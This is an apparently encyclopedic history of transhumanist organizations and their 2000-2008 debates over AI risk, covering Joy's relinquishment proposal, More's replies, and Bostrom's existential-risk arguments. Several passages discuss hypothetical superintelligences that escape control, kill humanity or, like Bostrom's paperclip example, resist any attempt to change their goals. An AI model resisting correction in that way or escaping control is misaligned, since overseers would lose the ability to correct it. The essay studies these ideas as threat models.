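# Transhumanist organizations and the debate over AI risk, 2000 to 2008

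## The two organizations, their journals and their mailing lists

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and bounded intelligence. In the 2000s two small membership bodies made up most of the organized movement: the Extropy Institute, which developed in California, and the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which began in Europe. Much of the early argument about highly intelligent machines took place among their members, in journals and especially on mailing lists. Between 2000 and 2008 that argument focused on three proposals. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted researchers to give up certain dangerous technologies, others wanted to build artificial intelligence (AI) with safe values from the start, and a third group wanted governments to regulate AI.

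In 1990, the philosopher Max More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* quotes it: "a class of philosophies that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". Transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean a descendant of humanity who is free of the evolved limits of human bodies and brains.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Transhumanists cared so much about it because of a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which Bostrom retells in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can. Its successors would do the same, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. In 1993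 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would be technically possible within thirty years. He popularized the word "singularity" for what would follow, a conjectured point at which self-improving intelligence makes technological change extremely fast. Bostrom reports that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others did not expect progress in AI to cause very sudden change.

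### The Extropy Institute

The older organization grew out of a magazine. Max More had studied at Oxford and changed his surname from O'Connor before he moved from Britain to California. In 1988 he and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy*. Bell had coined the title that January as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several of the people involved, reports that the first print run was 50 copies and that the magazine later had several thousand subscribers, before it moved to the web in 1997.

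Accounts differ on when More and Bell founded the institute itself, even among its officers. Its last president gave 1990. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, gave 1992, as does Bostrom, and the institute's FAQ gives 1988, the year the magazine began. More was describing a tax-exempt corporation, so the group may have formed in 1990 and completed its legal paperwork in 1992, though neither officer explains the difference.

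According to More's 1997 text, full members paid $95 a year and students $30, for which they got a newsletter, conference discounts and a subscription to the Extropians mailing list. The third of the institute's five "Extro" conferences, in San Jose that August, drew 165 people to hear Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of molecular nanotechnology. The institute stayed small, though its council of advisors included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

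Bostrom thinks the mailing list, which dated from 1991, was perhaps the institute's most important activity, and recalls that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. A 1998 notice, *Extropians list to become two lists*, announced that one list would be open to everyone, including "anti-Extropian" readers, and would allow debate about the basics. The other would admit only paying members, who could discuss details without having to defend their shared values. The institute later renamed its general list extropy-chat and kept it open to non-members.

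On 3 May 2006 the institute's president, the artist Natasha Vita-More, told extropy-chat that the organization was closing. Vita-More (2006) wrote in *Extropy Institute's Future* that the board had voted unanimously and regarded its mission as "essentially completed". The website would become a reference library, and the people involved would turn to promoting the Proactionary Principle, More's guideline for decisions about new technology. In an account for the Lifeboat Foundation, a former board member cited "little financial support". The two explanations are compatible, and the second helps explain why an organization that still had plans for its main idea would shut down. The list continued after the institute closed, and some of the most useful exchanges on AI risk date from the month after the announcement.

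### The World Transhumanist Association

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher later at Oxford, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the WTA in early 1998 as an organization for transhumanists of all political views. According to Bostrom, they also wanted a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. The WTA's two founding documents were a short Transhumanist Declaration and a long *Transhumanist FAQ*, which is easy to confuse with the Extropy Institute's. Bostrom produced the WTA's FAQ, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. Pearce, More and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg were among those who contributed major parts or ideas. The FAQ was therefore close to a consensus text, which matters when people cite it as the movement's position on superintelligence.

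Hughes (2002), in *WTA Officers and Membership*, announced the results of a WTA board election on 20 January 2002. Bostrom was chair, and James Hughes, an American sociologist, was secretary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was an ordinary board member. Discussions on a mailing list of his had led to the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000. Its original purpose, as Goertzel described it that year, was to build a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that could rewrite its own code to become more and more intelligent. Safety became the institute's focus only later. A wider voting body, which included More and Vita-More, had adopted the WTA's constitution and chosen its interim board. WTA membership cost $25 a year, or $10 for students, retired and unemployed people and anyone in a developing country.

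Bostrom was still chair in August 2007, when he welcomed a new executive director in a press release that appears in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *James Clement Appointed Executive Director for the World Transhumanist Association* (2007). Hughes, the first executive director, held the post from the spring of 2004 until November 2006, and stayed on as secretary after he resigned. In his resignation statement, which appears in the blog post *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), he counted about 3,800 active members in more than a hundred countries, twice as many as when he started. He also described running two nonprofit organizations without a salary, alongside a paid job, a radio show and a family. The WTA hired its first staff member while he was executive director.

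The membership grew to about 5,000 in 2007, according to Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, a retrospective for the religion-and-science journal *Zygon*. Bailey (2004), in *The Transhumans Are Coming!*, reported that only about 125 people attended the 2004 annual conference in Toronto.

Hughes was also running the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that he and Bostrom founded as an academic complement to the WTA's activism. The founding date in Bostrom's history, 2004, must be right, because the IEET took over the WTA's journal in November of that year. Hughes gives the date as 2005 in *Zygon*.

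That journal had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, with Bostrom as its first editor. It became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* when the IEET took control, according to the *Journal History* of the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, as it was later renamed. *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (Blackford 2008) lists the editors in order as Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Mark Walker, Hughes and, from January 2008, Russell Blackford. Hughes was signing as editor by January 2006, so for most of that year he ran the WTA, the think tank and the journal at once.

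The Journal of Evolution and Technology published very little about AI risk, and the argument over it is found mainly on the mailing lists. The journal's contents list has 86 items from 2001 to 2008, counting reviews and editorials, and none from 2000. Going by titles and known subject matter, about two of them deal with danger from AI. One is Bostrom's paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and AI is only one of its topics. The other is a January 2008 article by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, on the technology of mind and a new social contract. A looser count would add a few, such as a debate between Hanson and Hughes and a survey of "singularity warfare". Even so, the special issues on religion (eight items) and on the ethics of enhancement (sixteen) each contain more items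 than the journal published on AI risk in the whole period.

### Libertarians and democratic transhumanists

The two bodies differed in politics as well as in tone, and the quarrels about AI inherited the difference. Extropianism is More's version of transhumanism, optimistic about progress and, in its early years, strongly libertarian. Until 1997 its official principles included "Spontaneous Order", the idea that good social arrangements emerge from free exchange without anyone planning them. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, replaced this with "Open Society", a milder phrase, but the case against central control survived the change. It rests on three premises:

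- No group of experts can understand a whole economy and society well enough to control it.
- Coercive power corrupts the people who hold it and leads them to suppress rival ideas.
- Many voluntary experiments running side by side will improve institutions better than a single central plan.

More concluded that reform should be piecemeal and voluntary. He endorsed "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but had doubts about who should enforce that caution.

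Hughes named the rival view democratic transhumanism and gave its main statement in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He wanted enhancement technologies to be safe and available to everyone, and individuals to control their own bodies. Extropians could accept individual control, but they disagreed with Hughes about safety and access because he thought these required a democratic state that regulates for safety, funds research and pays for access through universal health care. Bostrom, who worked with both camps, also thought the key difference was how large a role government should have.

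Each side described the other unkindly. Hughes, writing in *Zygon*, aligned extropianism with anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets should replace the state entirely, and wrote that extropians blamed regulation for the slow pace of science and medicine. He presented the WTA as more inclusive and less millennial. By contrast, the Extropy Institute's FAQ says that extropians "generally favor market mechanisms", but that some accept public subsidy of basic research or certain regulations, others want a minimal state, and a few would like to turn law-making itself into a market. The same answer excludes socialists, along with Stalinists, fascists and theocrats. It adds that "democratic transhumanists" are sometimes socialists who use the word democracy for a plan to force everyone to fit their notion of equality.

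Neither portrait is quite fair. Goertzel, a critic of extropianism, thought in 2000 that the vast majority of extropians were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. That supports Hughes's description of the membership. But by then the institute's official texts allowed for a modest state, and "anarcho-capitalist" fits its early years better than its last ones. Hughes had openly belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, so it was fair to call him a socialist. But he was also an avowed anti-communist, and his models were parties like the German and Swedish Social Democrats, whose policies were far from central control of all economic activity.

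Whether the WTA as a whole leaned left is a separate matter, and there are figures for it. Critics on extropy-chat had called the association socialist. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, answered them on the same list with two polls of the members. Added up under his own headings, the main results were these:

| How members described their politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, including "European Liberal" | 23% | 22% |
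| Socialist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, green, social democrat or US-style liberal | 21% | 21% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |

The rest were moderates, people with no politics, or advocates of some future system. Everyone on the left made up 35% in 2003 and 38% in 2005, as Hughes stressed when rebutting the charge of socialism. Six years later, in *Zygon*, he wrote that left-wingers had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives two to one in surveys from 2003, 2005 and 2007. The table gives ratios of about 1.3 for 2003 and 1.6 for 2005. The 2005 ratio rises to just over two if European liberals, such as Dutch or German ones, are not counted as libertarians. The safer reading is that the WTA had a left-leaning plurality and a large libertarian minority.

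The camps also had formal ties. In 2006 the Extropy Institute was an affiliate of the WTA, and More and Vita-More were its honorary vice-chairs. Hughes dates the real break to after 2008, when libertarians and believers in a coming singularity campaigned to push the left off the WTA's board. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009.

### One thread on four lists

By the mid-2000s, people could argue about superintelligence on at least four mailing lists. Extropy-chat was the oldest. Hughes had introduced the WTA's list, wta-talk, in 2002 as its version of the extropian list, and said he hoped for fewer messages and a strong moderator to remove abusive posters. Yudkowsky ran SL4, whose subscribers took the prospect of superintelligence as their starting point. The AGI list was for people trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind.

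The same people wrote on all four lists, and often sent a single message to several at once. In May 2003 Hibbard posted *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), an attack on the Singularity Institute's guidelines for safe AI, to both SL4 and the AGI list. On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky sent *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) to SL4 and copied it to the WTA's list, extropy-chat, the AGI list and several smaller ones. He was circulating drafts of two chapters, one on biases in human judgement and the other on AI as a global risk, for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was co-editing.

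Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied the next day on the same four lists, complaining that Yudkowsky had criticized an old proposal of his and ignored its replacements. On 10 June Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied on extropy-chat, praising the chapter on biases and starting to question the one on AI. Hanson had edited the WTA's journal, Yudkowsky had served on the WTA's board, and the chapters were for a book by the WTA's chair. The institute that ran extropy-chat had announced its closure five weeks earlier.

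## Relinquishment: Bill Joy's proposal and the transhumanist replies

The proposal to give up dangerous research came from outside both organizations. Bill Joy was the chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had spent his career on operating systems and microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Until then he had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. He now believed that three technologies threatened human survival: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included AI. He proposed relinquishment, which means no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge because the resulting technologies are too dangerous.

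### Joy's argument

Joy's case has four premises:

- The three technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a self-copying machine can multiply after its release.
- Small groups could use them. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, whereas these technologies would require little more than knowledge.
- Defences will not be ready in time, and building them would be about as dangerous as the threats themselves.
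- The result could be human extinction, and no gain in knowledge or wealth is worth a high risk of that.

He concluded that the only realistic choice was to limit the technologies by limiting the search for the knowledge behind them.

The premise about defences matters most, because nobody would need to give up the research if good defences were possible. Joy gave his best argument for it when discussing nanotechnology. Drexler had suggested protecting the natural world with a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, and Joy objected that such a system might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. For robotics and genetic engineering, he only asserted that similar difficulties would arise.

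Joy's fears about AI also had less to do with runaway copying than the first premise implies. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his time, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot that could then make evolved copies of itself. Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave him the idea that superior robots in a free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live.

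Joy thought relinquishment could work because governments had done it before. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally after realizing that they were hard to invent but easy for others to copy. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. For the new technologies, he wanted similar inspections on a far larger scale, including online, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violators. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their trade secrets.

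The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent for relinquishment than Joy made it sound. It required armies to give up a weapon, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up products that might cure diseases. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons in secret after joining the 1972 treaty.

### More's reply

On 7 May 2000, More answered Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He complained that Joy had ignored years of earlier thinking. This was only partly fair, because Joy had described rereading Drexler's main book and had mentioned the institute Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology.

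More first objected that a worldwide halt could not work, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, cures and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so they had little hope of stopping every company and hidden group. He thought a partial halt would be worse than none, because only careful developers would obey it, and they would then lack the knowledge to defend themselves against malicious developers who carried on. More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work harder on defences.

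This is a good argument against a pledge that only the well-meaning would keep. It is much weaker against narrower limits, some of which More himself accepted. He endorsed what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, in which developers voluntarily avoid inherently dangerous methods where safer ones exist. One example was Drexler's advice to design nanomachines that stop working without some rare ingredient. Bostrom's differential technological development, a proposal to slow harmful technologies and speed up protective ones, is a similar middle position. Nuclear weapons did spread, but only to a few countries, and even an imperfect limit can give people time to prepare.

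Whether buying time is enough depends on how much harm one defector can do. If a single small group can cause a catastrophe, as Joy believed, a treaty that binds almost everyone can still fail, and inspectors would have to watch almost everyone. Joy's premise therefore makes his own remedy much harder to enforce. It also means that More's defences would have to stop every such group.

More also called relinquishment unethical. Billions of people were suffering from disease and hunger, and implants were already restoring hearing and sight to some. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because they are used to it. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring eternal life. More granted that relinquishment would be rational if it greatly reduced the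 risk of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he thought it would require a great deal and would probably increase the risk.

The ethical objection therefore depends on the practical one. Extinction would also kill the patients More wanted to save, so their suffering counts decisively against relinquishment only if relinquishment does little for safety. More tried to separate the two objections. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and progress. But extinction would end that search too. His claim is plausible if relinquishment brings a small gain in safety and a large loss of progress, but hard to defend if the gain is large and the loss is small.

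### Merging with machines

More took runaway AI more seriously than genetic engineering, which he dismissed as an insignificant danger. He granted that transhumanists must keep working on the problem of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", and he called for more thought about how to limit it. He named no technical safeguard for AI, though he could point to particular safe designs for nanotechnology.

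Faster development in open societies may help against an enemy who is building a weapon, but it does not protect against an AI that escapes control. Such an AI could just as well come from a well-meaning laboratory in a free country, and hurrying would leave that laboratory less time to find its mistakes.

More's main answer was that people should merge with the machines. He borrowed the phrase "embrace and extend" from business strategy, where it describes a company adopting a rival technology and building on it rather than suppressing it. People would connect their organizations and eventually their bodies to intelligent machines, so that humans and machines would never become opposing sides. The risk would shrink as people absorbed each advance faster.

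More's plan works only if people can keep up with AI. A program that rewrites its own code might improve as fast as its computer allows, while brain implants need surgery, testing and time to learn. The plan therefore depends on AI advancing slowly, but the runaway AI that More had just called a danger would advance quickly. He had some reason to expect slow progress, since he thought AI seemed to recede with every step towards it. That is a reason to think runaway AI is unlikely, but it would not help people keep up if runaway AI appeared.

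Joy discussed Kurzweil's picture of humans gradually merging with machines and rejected it, because he thought a person downloaded into a machine would probably no longer be human in any sense we understand. More also wrote, incorrectly, that Joy never discussed this picture, and he left the question of losing our humanity for a separate response.

### "Mind children"

Members of the Extropians list had already discussed that question in March, before most of them had read the essay. M. E. Smith told the list that Joy wanted to prevent the end of humanity, and that many members would disagree with Joy but most of the human race would side with him.

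In a reply of 13 March, a member whose name is missing from the archive distinguished two meanings of "the end of humanity". In the first, biological humans change or disappear, but minds that resemble ours continue. In the second, no such minds are left, for example because self-copying nanomachines have consumed everything. The member wrote that Extropians did not want the second outcome but accepted that people might one day become entirely nonbiological.

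Moravec went further. According to the same member, he found it acceptable for no human now alive to survive, as long as robots and AIs we had made replaced us. Moravec called them our "mind children" and thought it no more tragic for them to succeed us than for biological children to do so. The member added that parents do not fight their children to avoid being replaced, and suspected that hostility to AI was an evolved reflex that needed a better justification.

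The distinction is useful, but the analogy with children has two problems. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, which is very different from accepting that their children may kill them. Children also usually share much of what their parents care about, and nothing guarantees that a machine will. An AI could be brilliant and still fill the world with things that no human would value. That outcome doesn't clearly fit either of the member's two meanings, since such a world would contain plenty of intelligence.

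Ken Clements, who had read Joy's essay by 14 March, expected it to be a turning point because the public would learn from it that these technologies were real. He was calm about the danger, writing that species come and go and that nobody controls technology anyway. Neither point shows that people should be content to go extinct. If nobody controls technology, More's advice to steer it towards defences is as hopeless as Joy's advice to stop.

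When another member of the list mocked Joy's talk of "extreme evil", Yudkowsky, by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, replied on 17 February 2001 that Joy was perfectly right. The threats were all "more or less real", he wrote, but Joy's remedies were unworkable and came from a kind of permanent panic. He did not explain in that message why they were unworkable. He agreed with Joy about most of the dangers, as few others on the list did, but needed a different way to address them.

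### The Proactionary Principle

More turned his objections to Joy into a general rule after the Extropy Institute's online conference in February 2004, which was about biotechnology rather than AI. The institute had also invited the speakers to discuss *Beyond Therapy*, a critical report on human enhancement from President Bush's bioethics council. Their main target was the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. Its strong form requires precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and requires the activity's proponents to prove that it is safe.

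In *The Proactionary Principle*, More shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wants to restrict a technology, because he considered the freedom to innovate valuable. He argued that the case for a restriction must rest on the available science instead of public fears, and must count the losses the restriction would cause, including the benefits people would miss. More allowed restrictions only where the possible harm is both fairly likely and severe, and then only in proportion to that harm. He gave proven dangers priority over hypothetical ones, immediate over distant, more certain over less certain, and irreversible over temporary.

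The text does not mention AI, and its criteria conflict when applied to AI. A hostile superintelligence would rank near the bottom of the list because in 2004 it was hypothetical, distant and uncertain, but its irreversibility would move it up. More told his readers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, and a small chance of extinction can outweigh almost everything else in that calculation. He did not explain which consideration should take priority.

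More wanted people to learn by trying things and repairing the damage, which raises a further difficulty. In *The rise of AI* (2023), David Wood, a fellow futurist, made this objection to a later essay of More's on AI. He distinguished "harm", which people can survive and learn from, from "ruin", which leaves nobody to learn. He argued that trial and error suits harm, but a risk of ruin calls for a more careful approach.

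More replied to Wood that his principle starts from a presumption in favour of innovation but still allows caution. He wanted existing liability law to hold AI companies responsible, and he opposed a central AI department because he expected industry to capture it. Joy had noted in a footnote to his 2000 essay that no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make anyone bear the full cost of that risk. More's reply works for ordinary accidents but does little about catastrophes on that scale.

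Supporters still saw the principle as an answer to Joy. *The Proactionary Principle*, a post on the life-extension site Fight Aging!, equated relinquishment with the precautionary principle and blamed it for millions of avoidable deaths. By November 2005 More was writing a book around the idea, as he told extropy-chat when he asked for comments on a new version. In her closing letter of 2006, Vita-More called it the concept with the most potential to serve humanity. She thought it could narrow the growing gap between conservatives and people who wanted progress, and teach the public about the future. The choice makes sense for an institute that had spent its last years arguing with opponents of biotechnology, but More had not designed the principle, which became the institute's main legacy, with superintelligence in mind.

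### Religious patterns

Some critics thought the hopes and the fears had a common source in religion. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Hughes defined millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one after its destruction. He found the pattern in Christianity, Islam and Chinese peasant revolts, as well as in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed to rest on science or the nation. Earlier research had shown that culture and personality affect how people judge familiar risks such as handguns and nuclear power. Hughes argued that threats to the whole species bring out deeper biases, which can make people overestimate or underestimate the danger.

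The blog post *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), published that April, lists the four errors Hughes warned against: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism, the belief that a chosen few will save everyone. In the quarrel over Joy, More's confidence about merging looks like utopian optimism, and Clements's indifference about extinct species looks like fatalist passivity. Hughes did not want to abolish such feelings, because he thought they could motivate useful work. He also did not think that finding these errors in an argument refuted it. He opposed relinquishment himself, but took catastrophic risks seriously.

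Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, was far harsher in 2007. He attacked what he called "superlative" talk about technology, and regarded believers in the singularity as a cult with its own last days and superhuman beings. A commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" replied to his criticisms one by one, conceding that talk of literal immortality was unjustified, that libertarian dogma was common among transhumanists, and that many of them paid too little attention to mainstream doubts about AI. But the commenter denied that a resemblance to religion shows whether a belief is true, arguing that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons and only the evidence can show which of them works.

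Another commenter answered with Bertrand Russell's rule that people should act only on what they think is probably true, and hold back if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Russell's example was burning heretics, which he thought wrong if there was even a slight chance that the theology behind it was false. Utilitarian objected that the rule would also forbid most political donations and much medical research, since a single gift rarely has a better than even chance of changing the outcome. This is a fair objection to requiring that a belief be probably true, but it doesn't answer Russell's warning about disastrous mistakes. That warning doesn't count against donations to AI safety research, because a wasted donation is not a disaster, but it has much more force against drastic measures.

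### More and Yudkowsky in 2026

More and Yudkowsky met again online on 9 January 2026, with Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, and discussed drastic measures. The event was part of Vita-More's Human+ AI Project, which accuses Yudkowsky on its web page of treating speculation as prediction. The fullest signed account, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), is by a transhumanist who openly sides with the optimists.

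Yudkowsky's views had changed greatly since 2001. He now regarded Friendly AI, his early plan for a benevolent machine, as a failed project because developers build AI whose inner workings nobody understands. He argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence that way, everyone will die. He proposed a global treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. This is relinquishment of one technology, with a means of enforcement that Joy never suggested. It also answers More's earlier complaint that a halt binds only those who agree to it.

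More's position had changed much less. He again stressed that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI might save them. According to an unsigned summary of the recording, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he also warned that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and he doubted that different AIs with different training would all turn against people. Sandberg added that any treaty would be hard to enforce because AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, which will make it harder for inspectors to detect than a uranium plant.

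Yudkowsky thought that he and the others disagreed about facts and predictions, not values. In 2000 More had suspected that he and Joy disagreed about both. Yudkowsky and More shared some interest in making people smarter. More had wanted people to merge with AI so that they could keep up with it. Yudkowsky had some hope for enhanced humans because many people start out kind and others can check whether they stay that way. But he wanted AI development to stop in the meantime.

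## Superintelligence and Friendly AI: Bostrom's case and the dispute over values

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence with good values, and did not want AI development to stop. Bostrom, who chaired the WTA, argued for building one as soon as people could do it carefully. Both thought that a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone. Bostrom compared that danger with other threats to humanity, and Yudkowsky wrote a book-length plan for avoiding it.

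### Existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), published in the WTA's journal, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft affects one person, who can recover, whereas a genocide permanently destroys a whole people. An existential risk threatens everybody and allows no recovery, because intelligent life from Earth either dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. By this definition, the two world wars were not existential disasters, but a permanent worldwide tyranny could be one even if it killed nobody. Bostrom thanked Joy, among others, for discussing the subject with him.

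Bostrom had two main reasons for treating these risks separately. The first was that trial and error fails when a disaster leaves no survivors, a point Wood later pressed against More. The second was that everyone benefits when existential risk falls, whether or not they helped to reduce it, so people and countries have too little selfish reason to contribute.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never reaches the posthuman stage. In a "shriek", a posthuman world arises but achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things people value.

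Bostrom ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth in his list of bangs, which runs roughly from most to least likely. The first three are the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. He lists flawed superintelligence again among the shrieks, because a machine with faulty goals might create a poor future instead of ending life.

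Bostrom offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion, but was firmer about the total risk. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This was a personal judgement, not derived from separate figures for each danger. He added that even a 1% chance would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. Readers who find 25% far too high can therefore still accept most of his advice.

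### The WTA's public position

Bostrom (2003) repeated much of this in version 2.1 of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which the WTA published. He now called any figure below 20% "unduly optimistic" but did not explain why he had lowered the minimum.

Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that the AI systems of the time and their near-term successors posed no threat to human existence, but that a superintelligence could threaten it in two ways. Its designers might give it goals that were hostile or indifferent to human welfare, and it could then cause our extinction. Or it might serve only one person or a small group, such as its programmers or the company that paid for it. Humanity might survive that, but he still counted it as an existential risk because at most a tiny fraction of people would enjoy the benefits of a posthuman future.

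If programmers learn to make a machine reliably do what its owners want, it will be less likely to kill everyone by mistake, but it will also obey selfish owners more reliably.

Bostrom's main safeguard was a burden of proof. He wrote that before anyone switched on a superintelligence, its builders should have to show convincingly that doing so was safer than the alternatives. A year later, More's Proactionary Principle put the burden on people who wanted restrictions. Because Bostrom's test is comparative, builders could launch a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone if they showed that waiting was more dangerous. He did not say who would judge their case.

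### Which technology should come first

Bostrom thought the kind of ban Joy wanted would fail. In the 2002 article he argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology that needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still achieves most of its purpose if some people violate it, but a single escaped machine that copies itself could destroy the biosphere. He proposed differential technological development instead, because people can still influence how quickly and in what order technologies arrive. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research on vaccines and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

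Bostrom thought force could be justified. He imagined that a laboratory had just built an assembler, a nanotechnology device that can make almost anything, at a time when destructive machines were much easier to design than defences against them. He argued that responsible countries should then restrict assemblers until defences were ready, press other countries to join them and, as a last resort, attack a country that refused. Yudkowsky's much later proposal about bombing data centres applies similar reasoning to AI.

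In 2003, however, Bostrom wanted AI to come quickly. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned from three premises:

- If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face its dangers anyway.
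- A superintelligence could greatly reduce the danger from nanotechnology, by advising on policy and by shortening the time between the first destructive machines and a working defence.
- Advanced nanotechnology would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence.

Humanity may therefore face only one great danger if superintelligence comes first, but it faces both if nanotechnology does. Bostrom allowed a possible exception in the 2002 article, because nanotechnology would make it easier to copy human minds into computers, which some people might prefer as a route to superintelligence.

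The argument also assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and that a safe superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk completely. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If superintelligence comes first, it is 90%. But if haste raised the risk from superintelligence above 19%, it would be better for nanotechnology to come first. Bostrom asked for great care, which takes time, but he did not discuss how much delay people should accept for it.

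He also gave little reason to think that the first superintelligence would be safe enough to help. His best argument was that a machine with friendliness as its top goal would not deliberately give it up. Such a machine judges every option, including changes to itself, by its current goals, and becoming unfriendly would make those goals harder to achieve. This is a good reason to expect goals to last, but it applies equally to bad ones, so if the builders made a mistake about the goal, it would be permanent. In the same paper Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists any attempt to change it.

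Bostrom hoped people could leave some of the hard questions to a superintelligence. They could ask it how they would judge an outcome if they were more intelligent and had thought about it for a very long time. But a superintelligence that did not already care about them would have no reason to answer honestly.

Bostrom's advice also has a timing problem. In the FAQ, he wrote that AI would become a serious risk only when its abilities approached those of humans, and that people should promote Friendly AI "at that point". But in his other 2003 paper, he wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days. Nobody could work out and test a theory of safe goals that quickly, so the work would have to begin much earlier.

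Later events have weakened the case for haste. The FAQ reports that specialists commonly guessed the first assembler would arrive around 2018, give or take a decade. AI has since advanced much faster than assemblers have, so developers no longer need to hurry to get superintelligence before nanotechnology.

### Delay against risk

Bostrom gave another reason for speed in the FAQ, writing that 150,000 people die every day, so each week's delay in life-extension technology means a million avoidable deaths. He wanted development to proceed "with maximal speed" in at least some fields. He also recommended, as a rule of thumb, acting to minimize existential risk. These aims conflict if more safety work would delay a superintelligence that could cure ageing.

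The following comparison uses Bostrom's death rate but is not his own. About 6.3 billion people were alive in 2003, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 63 million lives on average. At 150,000 deaths a day, that many people die in 60 weeks. A delay of up to 60 weeks would therefore be worthwhile if it made extinction one percentage point less likely. Removing a 20% risk entirely would justify a delay of about 23 years.

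The calculation probably exaggerates the number of deaths that delay would cause, because it assumes that the new technology would prevent every death from the day it arrived. But waiting does not reduce risk by itself, so a year's delay in which nobody learned anything about safety would lead to up to 55 million deaths with no benefit.

The result changes completely if future people also count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It has roughly 10¹³ stars, and if each supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

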